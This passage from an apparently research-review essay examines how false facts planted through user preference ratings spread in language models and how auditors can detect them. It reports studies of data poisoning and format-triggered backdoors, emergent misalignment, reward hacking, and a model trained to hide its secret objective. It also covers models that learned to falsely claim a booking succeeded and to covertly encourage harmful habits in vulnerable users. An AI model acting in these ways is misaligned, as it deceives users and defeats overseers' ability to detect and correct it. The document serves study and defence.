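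Models with fewer falsity words in the lens output tended to resist push-back more firmly, but the lens was a poor guide to individual facts. Within the model trained only on documents, the correlation between the number of falsity words for a fact and how often the model defended it was 0.03. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, it was −0.37, in the expected direction.

Finding no falsity words is also weaker evidence than finding some. The lens detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and according to Anthropic, the part of the activations it reads isn't involved in recalling simple facts. A model could therefore answer "Rome" from memory without any judgement of the answer's truth appearing in that part.

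### When training targets the test

That further stage shows how a belief score can rise without a matching change in belief. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. They measure belief in almost exactly the same way. They warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the fact's source, and that training a model against a measure makes that measure's results harder to trust.

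Their failed runs show the danger. In one, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. With an earlier reward that gave credit for indirect references to the prompt, the belief rate rose to 0.95, but when the model was asked directly about new facts, 78 to 93 per cent of the replies that accepted the fact cited the prompt.

User ratings create the same problem. If raters approve "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", training rewards the model for giving that answer when asked where the tower is. Its score on that question is then the weakest evidence of belief, so researchers should give the most weight to tests that look nothing like the rated prompts.

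### Telling a habit of speech from a belief

Preference-based training can separate what a model asserts from what it internally represents as likely. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared the two before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, models made positive claims more often, especially when their internal belief in the claim was low, and the link between belief and assertion weakened. Deceptive claims increased most when the model had no information about the truth. The study didn't plant particular facts, but its results suggest that training on ratings could realistically teach a model to assert a claim without believing it.

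The form of the rated answers may also matter. Sutradhar and Roger found that adding short question-and-answer examples did not raise the belief rate or teach the model to use the facts in practical tasks. They attribute this to the examples containing no reasoning. Rating one-line answers could have the same weakness, and rating long answers that work through the consequences of a claim might plant it more deeply.

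The chat format does not itself prevent deep belief. Slocum and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations, and the models showed strong belief in the planted claims. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on politically liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topics, but still influenced a separate task on gender bias. Neither study used ratings.

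Prompts that tell a model to say something false could limit how far the belief spreads. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt gave a false account and told the model to pretend it was true. The belief disappeared when they removed the prompt. Labelling training documents as false had no such effect, except on blatantly false claims. Hilel and colleagues' coin-flip prompts fall between these cases because they ask for a false statement without explicitly asking for a pretence. If the model learns to treat the claim as part of the game, the claim should appear mainly after similar prompts.

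The next table lists the results predicted for the Eiffel Tower under each possibility. The predictions are based on the experiments above, because nobody has run these tests on a fact planted by ratings.

| Test | Habit of speech | Playing along | Integrated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Plan a sightseeing trip to Rome | Leaves the tower out | Includes it | Includes it |
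| Where is it? (after a warning about false training) | Uncertain | Usually Paris | Rome |
| Directions to the tower in an emergency | Paris | Usually Paris | Rome |
| Standard truth probe on "It is in Rome" | False | Often true | True |

No single test separates an integrated belief from both role-play and a habit of speech. Practical tasks distinguish belief from a habit of speech but not from role-play, since prompted models also did well on them. A warning can reveal role-play, but a model might still repeat a well-practised phrase after being warned. It would be strong evidence of an integrated belief if the same model scored highly on practical tasks, under warnings, and when a false answer would do harm.

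"High" needs a standard, because even true facts that a model has just learned don't reach every task. If $P$ is the score for the planted claim, $T$ is the score for a matched true fact, and $P_0$ and $T_0$ are the corresponding scores of control models, the relative depth on a test is

$$D = \frac{P - P_0}{T - T_0}$$

Suppose the planted claim scores 80 per cent on direct questions against 5 for its control, and the true fact scores 85 against 10. Then $D$ is 75/75, or 1. If the planted claim scores 12 against 2 on practical tasks and the true fact scores 60 against 10, $D$ is 10/50, or 0.2. The model states the false claim as readily as the true one but uses it only a fifth as much, as we would expect if it had learned only a habit of speech. If the true fact also failed to reach practical tasks, $T - T_0$ would be close to zero and $D$ would be meaningless. The problem would then be the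 training method or the task.

These tests also need a model that already states the claim. Hilel and colleagues' model trained with direct access to the data is therefore a better starting point than the one from their main ratings-only experiment, whose free-form answers would not contain the claim to challenge in a debate.

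## Which kinds of spread make a planted belief dangerous

A planted belief can spread widely and do almost no harm. If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is 335 metres tall instead of 330, hardly anyone would be worse off, even if the model defends the figure in debate and uses it in every calculation. But a model that leaves out one security check in one kind of program could expose thousands of people to theft. The number of changed answers is therefore not enough to judge danger. A tester should also check whether the model uses the belief without stating it, whether ordinary questions bring it up, whether it resists correction, whether it survives later training, and whether it changes the model's character or aims.

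### Using the belief without stating it

People can check a claim only if they see it. Suppose a model has a false belief about the safe dose of a drug per kilogram of body weight. If a nurse asks for the figure, the model states it and the nurse can look it up. If the nurse asks for a dosing spreadsheet, the model puts the figure inside a formula, and the nurse may see only the results.

Models do use planted beliefs in this way. Models that Slocum and colleagues trained on synthetic documents used false claims in practical tasks, and the ratings in Hilel and colleagues' experiment led the model to write programs without a security check. Users' ratings may even favour hidden falsehoods, because users can't mark down an error they don't see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct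 with repeated rounds of KTO on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, which the simulated user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

The model in that experiment learned to deceive rather than to believe a particular false fact, but the same weakness in the ratings could also favor a planted fact. Hidden use matters most when people act on the model's work without checking it, as they often do with code.

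### Reaching ordinary questions

A belief that appears only in response to the attacker's prompts will mislead few people. For example, in the main ratings-only experiment of Hilel and colleagues, the claim about wags did not appear in free answers, so a user who asked about wags would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

Other kinds of training can make false facts spread further. *Layer of Truth* (2025) planted them through continued pretraining and reports that they persisted across prompt formats and affected some other tasks. Commonsense reasoning got worse, while most results on alignment benchmarks did not change significantly. The false beliefs also appeared in other languages, but more weakly. Slocum and colleagues did not see this weakening when they used synthetic documents, so a tester can't assume that a belief will stay in the language of the preference ratings.

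The reach of a behaviour may be partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach five models either unsafe advice or sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in one domain, such as medicine. They then compared how often the behaviour appeared in that domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in another, $p_{\text{out}}$. Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

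$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each pair of domains. For sycophancy, $\alpha$ was close to 0 and $\beta$ close to 1, so the behaviour was about as common in new domains as in the trained one. Unsafe advice carried over less to new domains. With invented values of −0.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 for $\beta$, a rate of 80 per cent in the trained domain would predict 50 per cent in the other, and a rate of 50 per cent would predict 31 per cent.

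Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved models along the same line, so milder training reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well. Training only the last three layers flattened the line for unsafe advice but made little difference to sycophancy. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line to predict the results of a model they had left out of the fit, it explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 per cent for unsafe advice.

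A single fact may not follow such a line, since it has no obvious counterpart in other domains. A tester could check by planting the fact at several strengths and plotting how often the model uses it in ordinary tasks against how often the model states it when asked directly.

### Resisting correction

A model that drops a false claim when a user objects may be safer, but only for users who already doubt the claim. If 5 per cent of users challenge a wrong answer, a model that always backs down still leaves the other 95 per cent misinformed. How well a planted belief holds up in debate is therefore a poor measure of harm to people who ask because they don't know.

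Whether a planted belief survives correction matters more when a second model reviews the first one's work or a search tool returns a correct account. The SDF models often gave up planted claims after reading a correct account, so the same belief could be much less harmful in a chatbot that searches before it answers.

### Surviving later training

A planted belief has more time to do harm if it survives developers' later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested how long false beliefs last. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, using pretraining data in which 0.1 per cent consisted of conversations that favoured a chosen answer. These answers covered 50 factual comparisons (for example, that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile) and 50 product comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO,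 the models still preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did, on questions they had not seen in training.

In the same study, a trigger meant to elicit unsafe answers had no consistent effect after the models' safety training. This fits the one-step formula, since safety training directly discourages unsafe answers, while ordinary ratings seldom concern the Yangtze.

Facts written in by model editing are less durable. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later fine-tuning removed some of them, and that training all the weights removed many more than LoRA did. Some edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning on unrelated data, so a planted fact that a tester can't find today could appear after an update. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes evidence that some effects of synthetic documents added between pretraining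 and post-training lasted through reinforcement learning, while others tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason. No one seems to have tested how long a fact planted through ratings lasts.

A belief can also affect what the model learns next, in ways that tests of the belief don't predict. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a task, such as ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways. A prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent the wider misalignment, so they tried to plant the same idea in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents.

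Jose and Stastny used synthetic documents to give Llama-3.3-70B a favourable view of reward hacking, and by the usual measures they succeeded. The model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it in debate. After they trained it to reward hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a link the model did not already have, later training produced those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents are better at adding an association than at overriding one. The models passed the belief tests in both cases, so those tests could not be used to predict the effects of later training.

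### From a false answer to a different character

The most worrying form of spread goes beyond the claim and its consequences. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. In the original tests, models trained on the same code did not do this if the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The change therefore depended on what writing the code implied about the writer, as well as on the code itself.

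Later experiments produced the effect with other data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice answered 168 prompts from outside those fields, and 27 to 35 per cent of their answers were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero.

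All of these models learned from harmful examples, but a planted fact need not look harmful. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that plain falsehoods can have the same effect, at least with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, a worse one was London, and the worst had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the worst.

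They then planted single false versions of news events, using 12 facts for which the model strongly preferred the truth. For each fact, they wrote two sets of false training answers. For the first, they told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both sets contained only questions and answers.

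The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first set, those with the strongest remaining representation of the true outcome, as measured by a truth probe, were the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The second correlation is uncertain because, with 12 facts, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93.

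A deeper belief could therefore be more dangerous in one respect and safer in another. A model that fully accepts a false claim will use it in more tasks, but a model that repeats the claim while still representing it as false may learn that it is the kind of assistant that lies. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because in the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the probe separated truth from falsehood less well in the most misaligned models, the reverse of the pattern for single facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point instead to a conflict between outputs, since those models wrote wrong answers but still preferred the right ones in multiple-choice tests.

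Hilel and colleagues trained on ratings and saw the opposite conflict, with the planted claim appearing only in multiple choice. Their coin-flip prompts, which stayed in the training data, may also have given the model an innocent reason to make the false statement. Either difference could change the result. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test DPO, so it is still unknown whether a false fact planted through ratings can misalign a model.

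### Harmless answers that add up to a persona

A model can also infer a character from answers that are each harmless. Betley and colleagues call such results *weird generalization*. In one experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues repeated, the training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Those 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. When a prompt asked for that format, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of their answers to general questions were misaligned. When the prompt didn't ask for it, they behaved normally.

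The format acted as a backdoor, and a person reading the 90 answers separately might have approved all of them. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example. This worked in nine of ten runs when the test prompt did not include the instruction. When it did, those nine models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so when told only to be funny while roleplaying.

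The same hidden pattern appeared when the training data mixed harmful and ordinary examples. When 20 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in a standard test, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as Python code. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its replies were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

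Further training on good answers reduced misalignment but did not fully eliminate it. A GPT-4o model was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. It still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

None of these experiments used ratings. Planted ratings are normally mixed with a much larger number of ordinary ones. If the planted ratings did change a model's character, the change might appear only in conversations that resemble the planted prompts. A tester should repeat the misalignment questions using the format and subject of those prompts.

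### From facts about training to a hidden aim

One line of work combines planted facts with preference tuning. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model with the secret objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, so that teams of auditors could try to find that objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

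The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then used DPO to train the model to exploit 46 of these biases. They held out five others by removing every training pair where a classifier found that one of the five applied. The model had therefore read about these five but had received no preference training on them.

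After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often. After supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often. So preference tuning taught the model to act on facts that the preference data did not cover.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation for the difference between the two methods. Their classifier may have missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied but the answer did not exploit it. Supervised fine-tuning on those examples would teach the model not to exploit the bias, while DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, and it may be that neither answer used the bias.

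The Llama model clearly learned to use the list of biases, but the evidence that it also learned a general aim of pleasing reward models is weak. To test for this aim, the researchers gave the model news articles, one of which described a new preference. They checked whether the model followed that preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to another source, such as a mathematician. The difference was small for the Llama model, and the margins of error largely overlapped. In a version built on Anthropic's Haiku, the difference grew by 11 points during training.

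A second round of DPO taught the model to hide what it was doing. Automated questioning could get it to reveal the objective before this round, but its confession rate was close to zero afterwards. Preference tuning can therefore both spread a behaviour and remove the answers that would reveal it.

Wang and Bau (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to show demographic biases in clinical reasoning and found that DPO kept them closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did. The behaviour could still spread widely, because a model can change little overall and yet apply a trained behaviour in many new places.

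### Broad changes and narrow ones

The clearest case in a deployed model of user ratings contributing to a broad, unintended change is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

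OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update changed the model's manner rather than planting a fact, and OpenAI cannot say how much of the change came from the ratings. Still, the change was broad enough to show up in many conversations, so OpenAI acted within days, which helped to limit the damage.

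A narrow change may produce no such warning. In another of their KTO experiments, Williams and colleagues had the model talk with simulated users about personal problems. Even when only 2 per cent of the users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions. It encouraged them in habits such as drug use and gave everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change. Adding safety data during training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

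A random sample of conversations could easily miss behaviour like this. If it appears in 2 per cent of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 36 per cent chance of missing it. The chance rises to 99.5 per cent if it appears in one conversation in 10,000.

Filters that read the training data may not help either. In each of the false-fact datasets from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples and a GPT-4o judge at most 1.2 per cent. Both flagged at least 76 per cent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A detector based on the model's activations responded to the false facts, but it could not predict which version would cause more misalignment.

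Deep integration can make a belief easier or harder to find. If a model applies a claim consistently, an auditor who asks about any of its consequences may notice it. But an auditor who looks for contradictions will find fewer, since the model's free answers, multiple-choice answers and reasoning all agree. Fewer questions reveal a shallow belief, but the model may answer the same question differently when it is asked in a different way.

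### A score for comparing beliefs

To compare two planted beliefs, a tester can estimate the harm each would do in a week:

$$H = u \times N \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of queries for which the belief is relevant, $u$ is the share of them in which the model uses it, and $h$ is the average harm per use. $u$ should be the increase in this share over that of a control model. The table uses invented numbers to compare the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome with a habit of leaving out a security check in programs that connect to a website.

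| | Tower in Rome | Missing security check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed queries per week | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Use rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average harm per use | $0.01 | $25 |
| Expected harm per week | $18,000 | $500,000 |

Most people who read that the tower is in Rome will laugh or lose a few seconds, so the average harm is a cent. The $25 average per flawed program assumes that one in 4,000 leads to a theft of $100,000. The security habit affects one fiftieth as many queries but does about 28 times as much harm. If the chance of theft were ten times lower, the habit would still cost $50,000 a week, so the ranking does not depend on a precise estimate.

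An average can hide rare but serious cases. Suppose that 20 people a week ask how to reach a relative who has collapsed at the tower, that the model sends a tenth of them to the wrong city, and that each such mistake costs $10,000. Those two mistakes add $20,000, more than all the other uses of the belief together. It is safer to split the queries into groups and add up the results:

$$H = \sum_{g} u_g \, N_g \, h_g$$

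Breadth still matters, because even a rare harm can affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time as 500 million. If flattery had led one in 100,000 of them to a bad decision, that would have been 5,000 people.

The score leaves out how long the belief lasts. The tower error totals $38,000, including the emergencies, if users report it within a week, and the missing check totals $13 million if nobody notices it for half a year. The score also treats every use as separate, although an attacker who knew about the flaw could exploit thousands of programs at once. It doesn't account for who is harmed, which matters when a model singles out vulnerable users.

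It works least well for changes in character, because nobody can list the exposed queries in advance. If planting a fact raised the rate of misaligned answers by only a tenth of a percentage point, a service that handles 100 million queries a week would give 100,000 more misaligned answers each week. Few of them would be about the fact, and they could range from rude remarks to dangerous medical advice.

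## How an auditor can map the spread

An auditor who knows which claim the ratings planted needs careful sampling to map how far it has spread. If they only suspect that something is wrong, they have to find the claim first. That search produces many false leads, and the auditor has to test each one before mapping it.

### Mapping a known claim

The auditor can treat the planted claim as the centre of a graph. A link joins two claims if they share a subject or object, or if one follows from the other. "People near the Eiffel Tower speak Italian" is one link from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". "The Arc de Triomphe is in Paris" is two links away, by way of the old fact that workers built the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The mapping then takes five steps:

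1. Write questions about claims at each distance, and mark in advance whether the planted belief should change each answer.
2. Ask the tuned model and the control model the same random sample of questions at each distance.
3. Where the tuned model's rate is clearly above the control's, check which topics the extra answers come from, and add claims linked to those topics.
4. Test the added claims with new questions, and repeat.
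5. Stop following a branch when the excess over the control is very likely below a limit set before the test.

The limit should depend on the possible harm. An excess of three percentage points may be tolerable for landmarks but not for drug doses. Step 4 uses new questions because a topic that stands out in a small sample often does so partly by luck, so the original answers tend to overstate the rate.

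Suppose the auditor asks 300 questions at each of four distances from the planted claim. A hit is a reply that states the claim, relies on it or wrongly applies its answer to something else, for example by putting the Louvre in Rome. All the questions one link away are about consequences of the claim. The numbers below are invented, and the margins of error are at the 95 per cent confidence level and assume the questions are independent.

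| Distance from the claim | Hits, tuned model | Hits, control | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the claim | 240 (80%) | 3 (1%) | 79 ± 5 |
| One link away | 96 (32%) | 6 (2%) | 30 ± 6 |
| Two links away | 18 (6%) | 6 (2%) | 4 ± 3 |
| No link | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The belief clearly spreads to its consequences, but the evidence that it spreads two links away is weak. If similarity among related questions doubles the variance, the margin of error at that distance grows from about 3 points to 4.4, and the excess could be zero.

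The topics of the hits help show where the belief has spread. Suppose 60 of the 300 questions two links away are about Paris landmarks, and these account for 13 of the tuned model's 18 hits and 1 of the control's 6. On the other 240 questions, each model has 5 hits. The auditor therefore writes 300 new questions about Paris landmarks only. The tuned model has 42 hits (14 per cent), which is lower than the 22 per cent in the small sample but still far above the control's 6 (2 per cent). On the next group, landmarks elsewhere in France, the tuned model has 6 hits and the control 5, so the excess is unlikely to be more than about 2.5 percentage points. If the limit is 3 points, the auditor can stop.

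### What zero hits can rule out

The last row of the table doesn't show that the claim never appears in unconnected answers. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no hits in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce no hits 5 per cent of the time is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor asks n independent questions and gets no hits, meaning no answers that show the planted belief, the 95 per cent upper limit on the hit rate is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 questions without a hit, the rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 hits a week if users ask a million questions of this kind. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 questions without a hit. If the questions are related and carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the limit rises to 3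 per cent.

The rule only bounds the average rate over all the questions the auditor might have asked, so the model could still give the planted answer to a few questions every time. If it always does so for one question in 200 and never for the others, a random sample of 300 questions has a 22 per cent chance of missing all the affected ones.

A full report should give the number of hits and questions for each combination of distance, question format and language. Four distances, three formats and three languages make 36 cells, or 10,800 questions per model at 300 per cell. To save money, the auditor could ask only 60 questions in the less important cells, but finding no hits in 60 questions is still consistent with a true hit rate of 5 per cent. If the auditor compares two models in all 36 cells, about two differences would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if the models were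 identical.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure deals with this by ranking the results from smallest p-value to largest and comparing the $k$-th p-value with $0.05 \times k/36$. It accepts the last result that falls below its threshold and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted differences should be false.

### Predicting where to look first

An auditor can't ask about every fact, so it helps to predict which answers will change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed GradSim, which measures how similar the gradients of two facts are before an edit. For a fact with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact with $q_y$ and $a_y$, it is

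$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

The cosine is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The reasoning is the same as for the one-step formula.

Dividing by the lengths of the gradients hides how far each answer moves. In the earlier two-weight example, the cosine with the training direction is 0.89 for "Italian" and −1 for the Louvre answer. The Louvre answer has the larger cosine in magnitude, but it moves only a quarter as far as "Italian". For a fact planted through ratings, the auditor should also compare the inner products themselves, and use the gradient of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

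Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits. The correlation between GradSim and how well the models applied an edit's consequences was as high as 0.85. But the results fell into two clusters, which they think were successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may reflect whether the edit worked at all.

GradSim also helped explain some errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a fact and its negation were very similar. When asked what language he speaks, the models often answered "Syria", which had a higher GradSim for that question than the correct answer, "Arabic". When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, both GradSim and performance were low.

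The measure showed no significant correlation with the change in the answer's probability on the two RippleEdits criteria for facts that should stay the same. It is therefore more useful for finding the consequences of an edit than for finding unintended changes to other facts.

A newer method, CLaRE, is meant to predict which other facts an edit will damage. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) compute the cosine between the model's activations for two facts, which requires no gradients. They take each activation at the last token of the fact's subject, in a middle layer that matters for recalling facts. They tested the method on pairs of an edited fact and a fact that should not have changed, drawn from a collection of 11,427 facts. The table shows how well each measure ranked the changes in log-probability after edits with AlphaEdit, where 1 would be a perfect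 ranking.

| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GPT-J | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.34 | 0.70 |

CLaRE was also 2.7 times faster and needed to store only one short list of numbers per fact. The correlations may be lower in an ordinary audit, because Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of observed changes. In a random sample, most changes would probably be small and harder to rank. CLaRE also predicts only the size of a change, not whether an answer will move towards the planted claim.

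Huang and colleagues measured how similar facts are to each other in the layer being edited, and found that the share of consequences that updated correctly did not rise steadily with similarity. An edit spreads easily to similar facts, which helps if both answers should change in the same way and hurts if they should change differently.

An auditor can also use similarity to build the graph. Graphical Impact Evaluation, the method that Wang and colleagues used to compare links with embeddings, tests only facts whose embedding similarity to the edited fact exceeds a chosen threshold. To check the method, they edited 100 facts in turn with MEMIT and linked each edited subject to the subjects that changed most. As this network grew, it became more like the similarity graph and less like the original graph of facts.

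Wang and colleagues report that their method found 90 per cent of the total effect with 10 per cent of the effort. That total combines several editing methods, and the ones that badly damaged the model probably account for most of it. They tested only GPT2-XL, and the pattern of connections in their similarity graph still differed from the pattern of the real effects.

All these studies used model editing, so we don't know how well the predictors work for preference tuning. An auditor can use the predictors to decide which questions to ask first, but should also ask a random sample. Questions chosen because they look vulnerable will overstate the average rate, and without the random sample the auditor wouldn't notice if the predictors had missed a whole topic.

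### Searching the ratings for an unknown claim

If the auditor doesn't know what the planted claim is, the preference data is the obvious place to start. Reading a random sample is a poor way to search it. When Hilel and colleagues mixed 100 planted examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, a random sample of 100 would have contained no planted examples 37 per cent of the time, and a reader might not notice one or two odd answers in the other samples.

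Repetition is easier to detect. The auditor can have a language model list the factual claims in every rated answer, group those that mean the same thing, and count them. Claims deserve a closer look if they recur often and the audited model gave them a low probability before tuning, or if their presence predicts an answer's rating unusually well. Suppose users approve 95 of 100 answers that call a wag an animal, and 5 of 100 that don't. Ordinary users rate answers for many reasons, such as length and tone, so such a sharp split over one claim is suspicious, particularly if the ratings come from a few accounts.

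This search works less well for plausible claims. A claim that the S&P 500 fell would not look unusual, and many honest users might ask about it in the same week, so the auditor would have to check it against the news.

An auditor can also have a model read the training data and predict its effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a model a dataset and asks for the most likely changes in a model fine-tuned on it, including new factual assumptions and changes on unrelated questions. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and point to a feature of the data. The auditor can then turn the predictions into questions for the tuned model and the control.

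The results of a search also depend on where the auditor looks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to find the hidden objective of the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The agent did better with only the pretraining data, which contained the documents that had planted the idea, than with all the training data. When it had all the data, it mostly searched the later stages, apparently because it expected the problem to come from there. An auditor who suspects the ratings could overlook a claim that came from pretraining.

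### Comparing replies before and after tuning

An auditor without the ratings can still compare the two models' replies. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They sort prompts into groups by topic and collect replies to the same prompts from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes one difference between them. Another model then scores new replies, with their source hidden, by how well they fit the description. The researchers count a difference only if the scores separate the two models after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

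To test the method, Pope and colleagues prompted a model to adopt one of 36 personas. At least one description matched the persona in every run, and on average 65 per cent of the unrelated topic groups revealed it. Unlike a persona, which affects many replies, a single planted fact may affect very few. If one prompt in 1,000 touches on the fact, a set of 20 prompts has only a 2 per cent chance of including one that does.

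What an auditor finds therefore depends heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also compared an edited model with its original. On prompts about personality and opinions, an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences passed the test for the edited model, compared with 108 for a model trained on reasoning examples. On questions about common misconceptions, about 13 of 15 passed for both models. An auditor looking for a planted fact should use factual prompts on many subjects, including those that users have rated most.

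An auditor can instead compare internal features. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) does this with sparse autoencoders to find side effects without the fine-tuning data. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an improved method of comparing replies performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders and usually found more abstract differences. Such differences can help an auditor notice that a model has become more flattering, but an auditor looking for a planted fact needs the specific claim.

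### Reading the model's activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study for this task. They give the copy a question containing placeholder tokens, rescale the activations in question to match the copy's own, and add them at the placeholder positions. The training set has about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and exercises in predicting the text around an activation.

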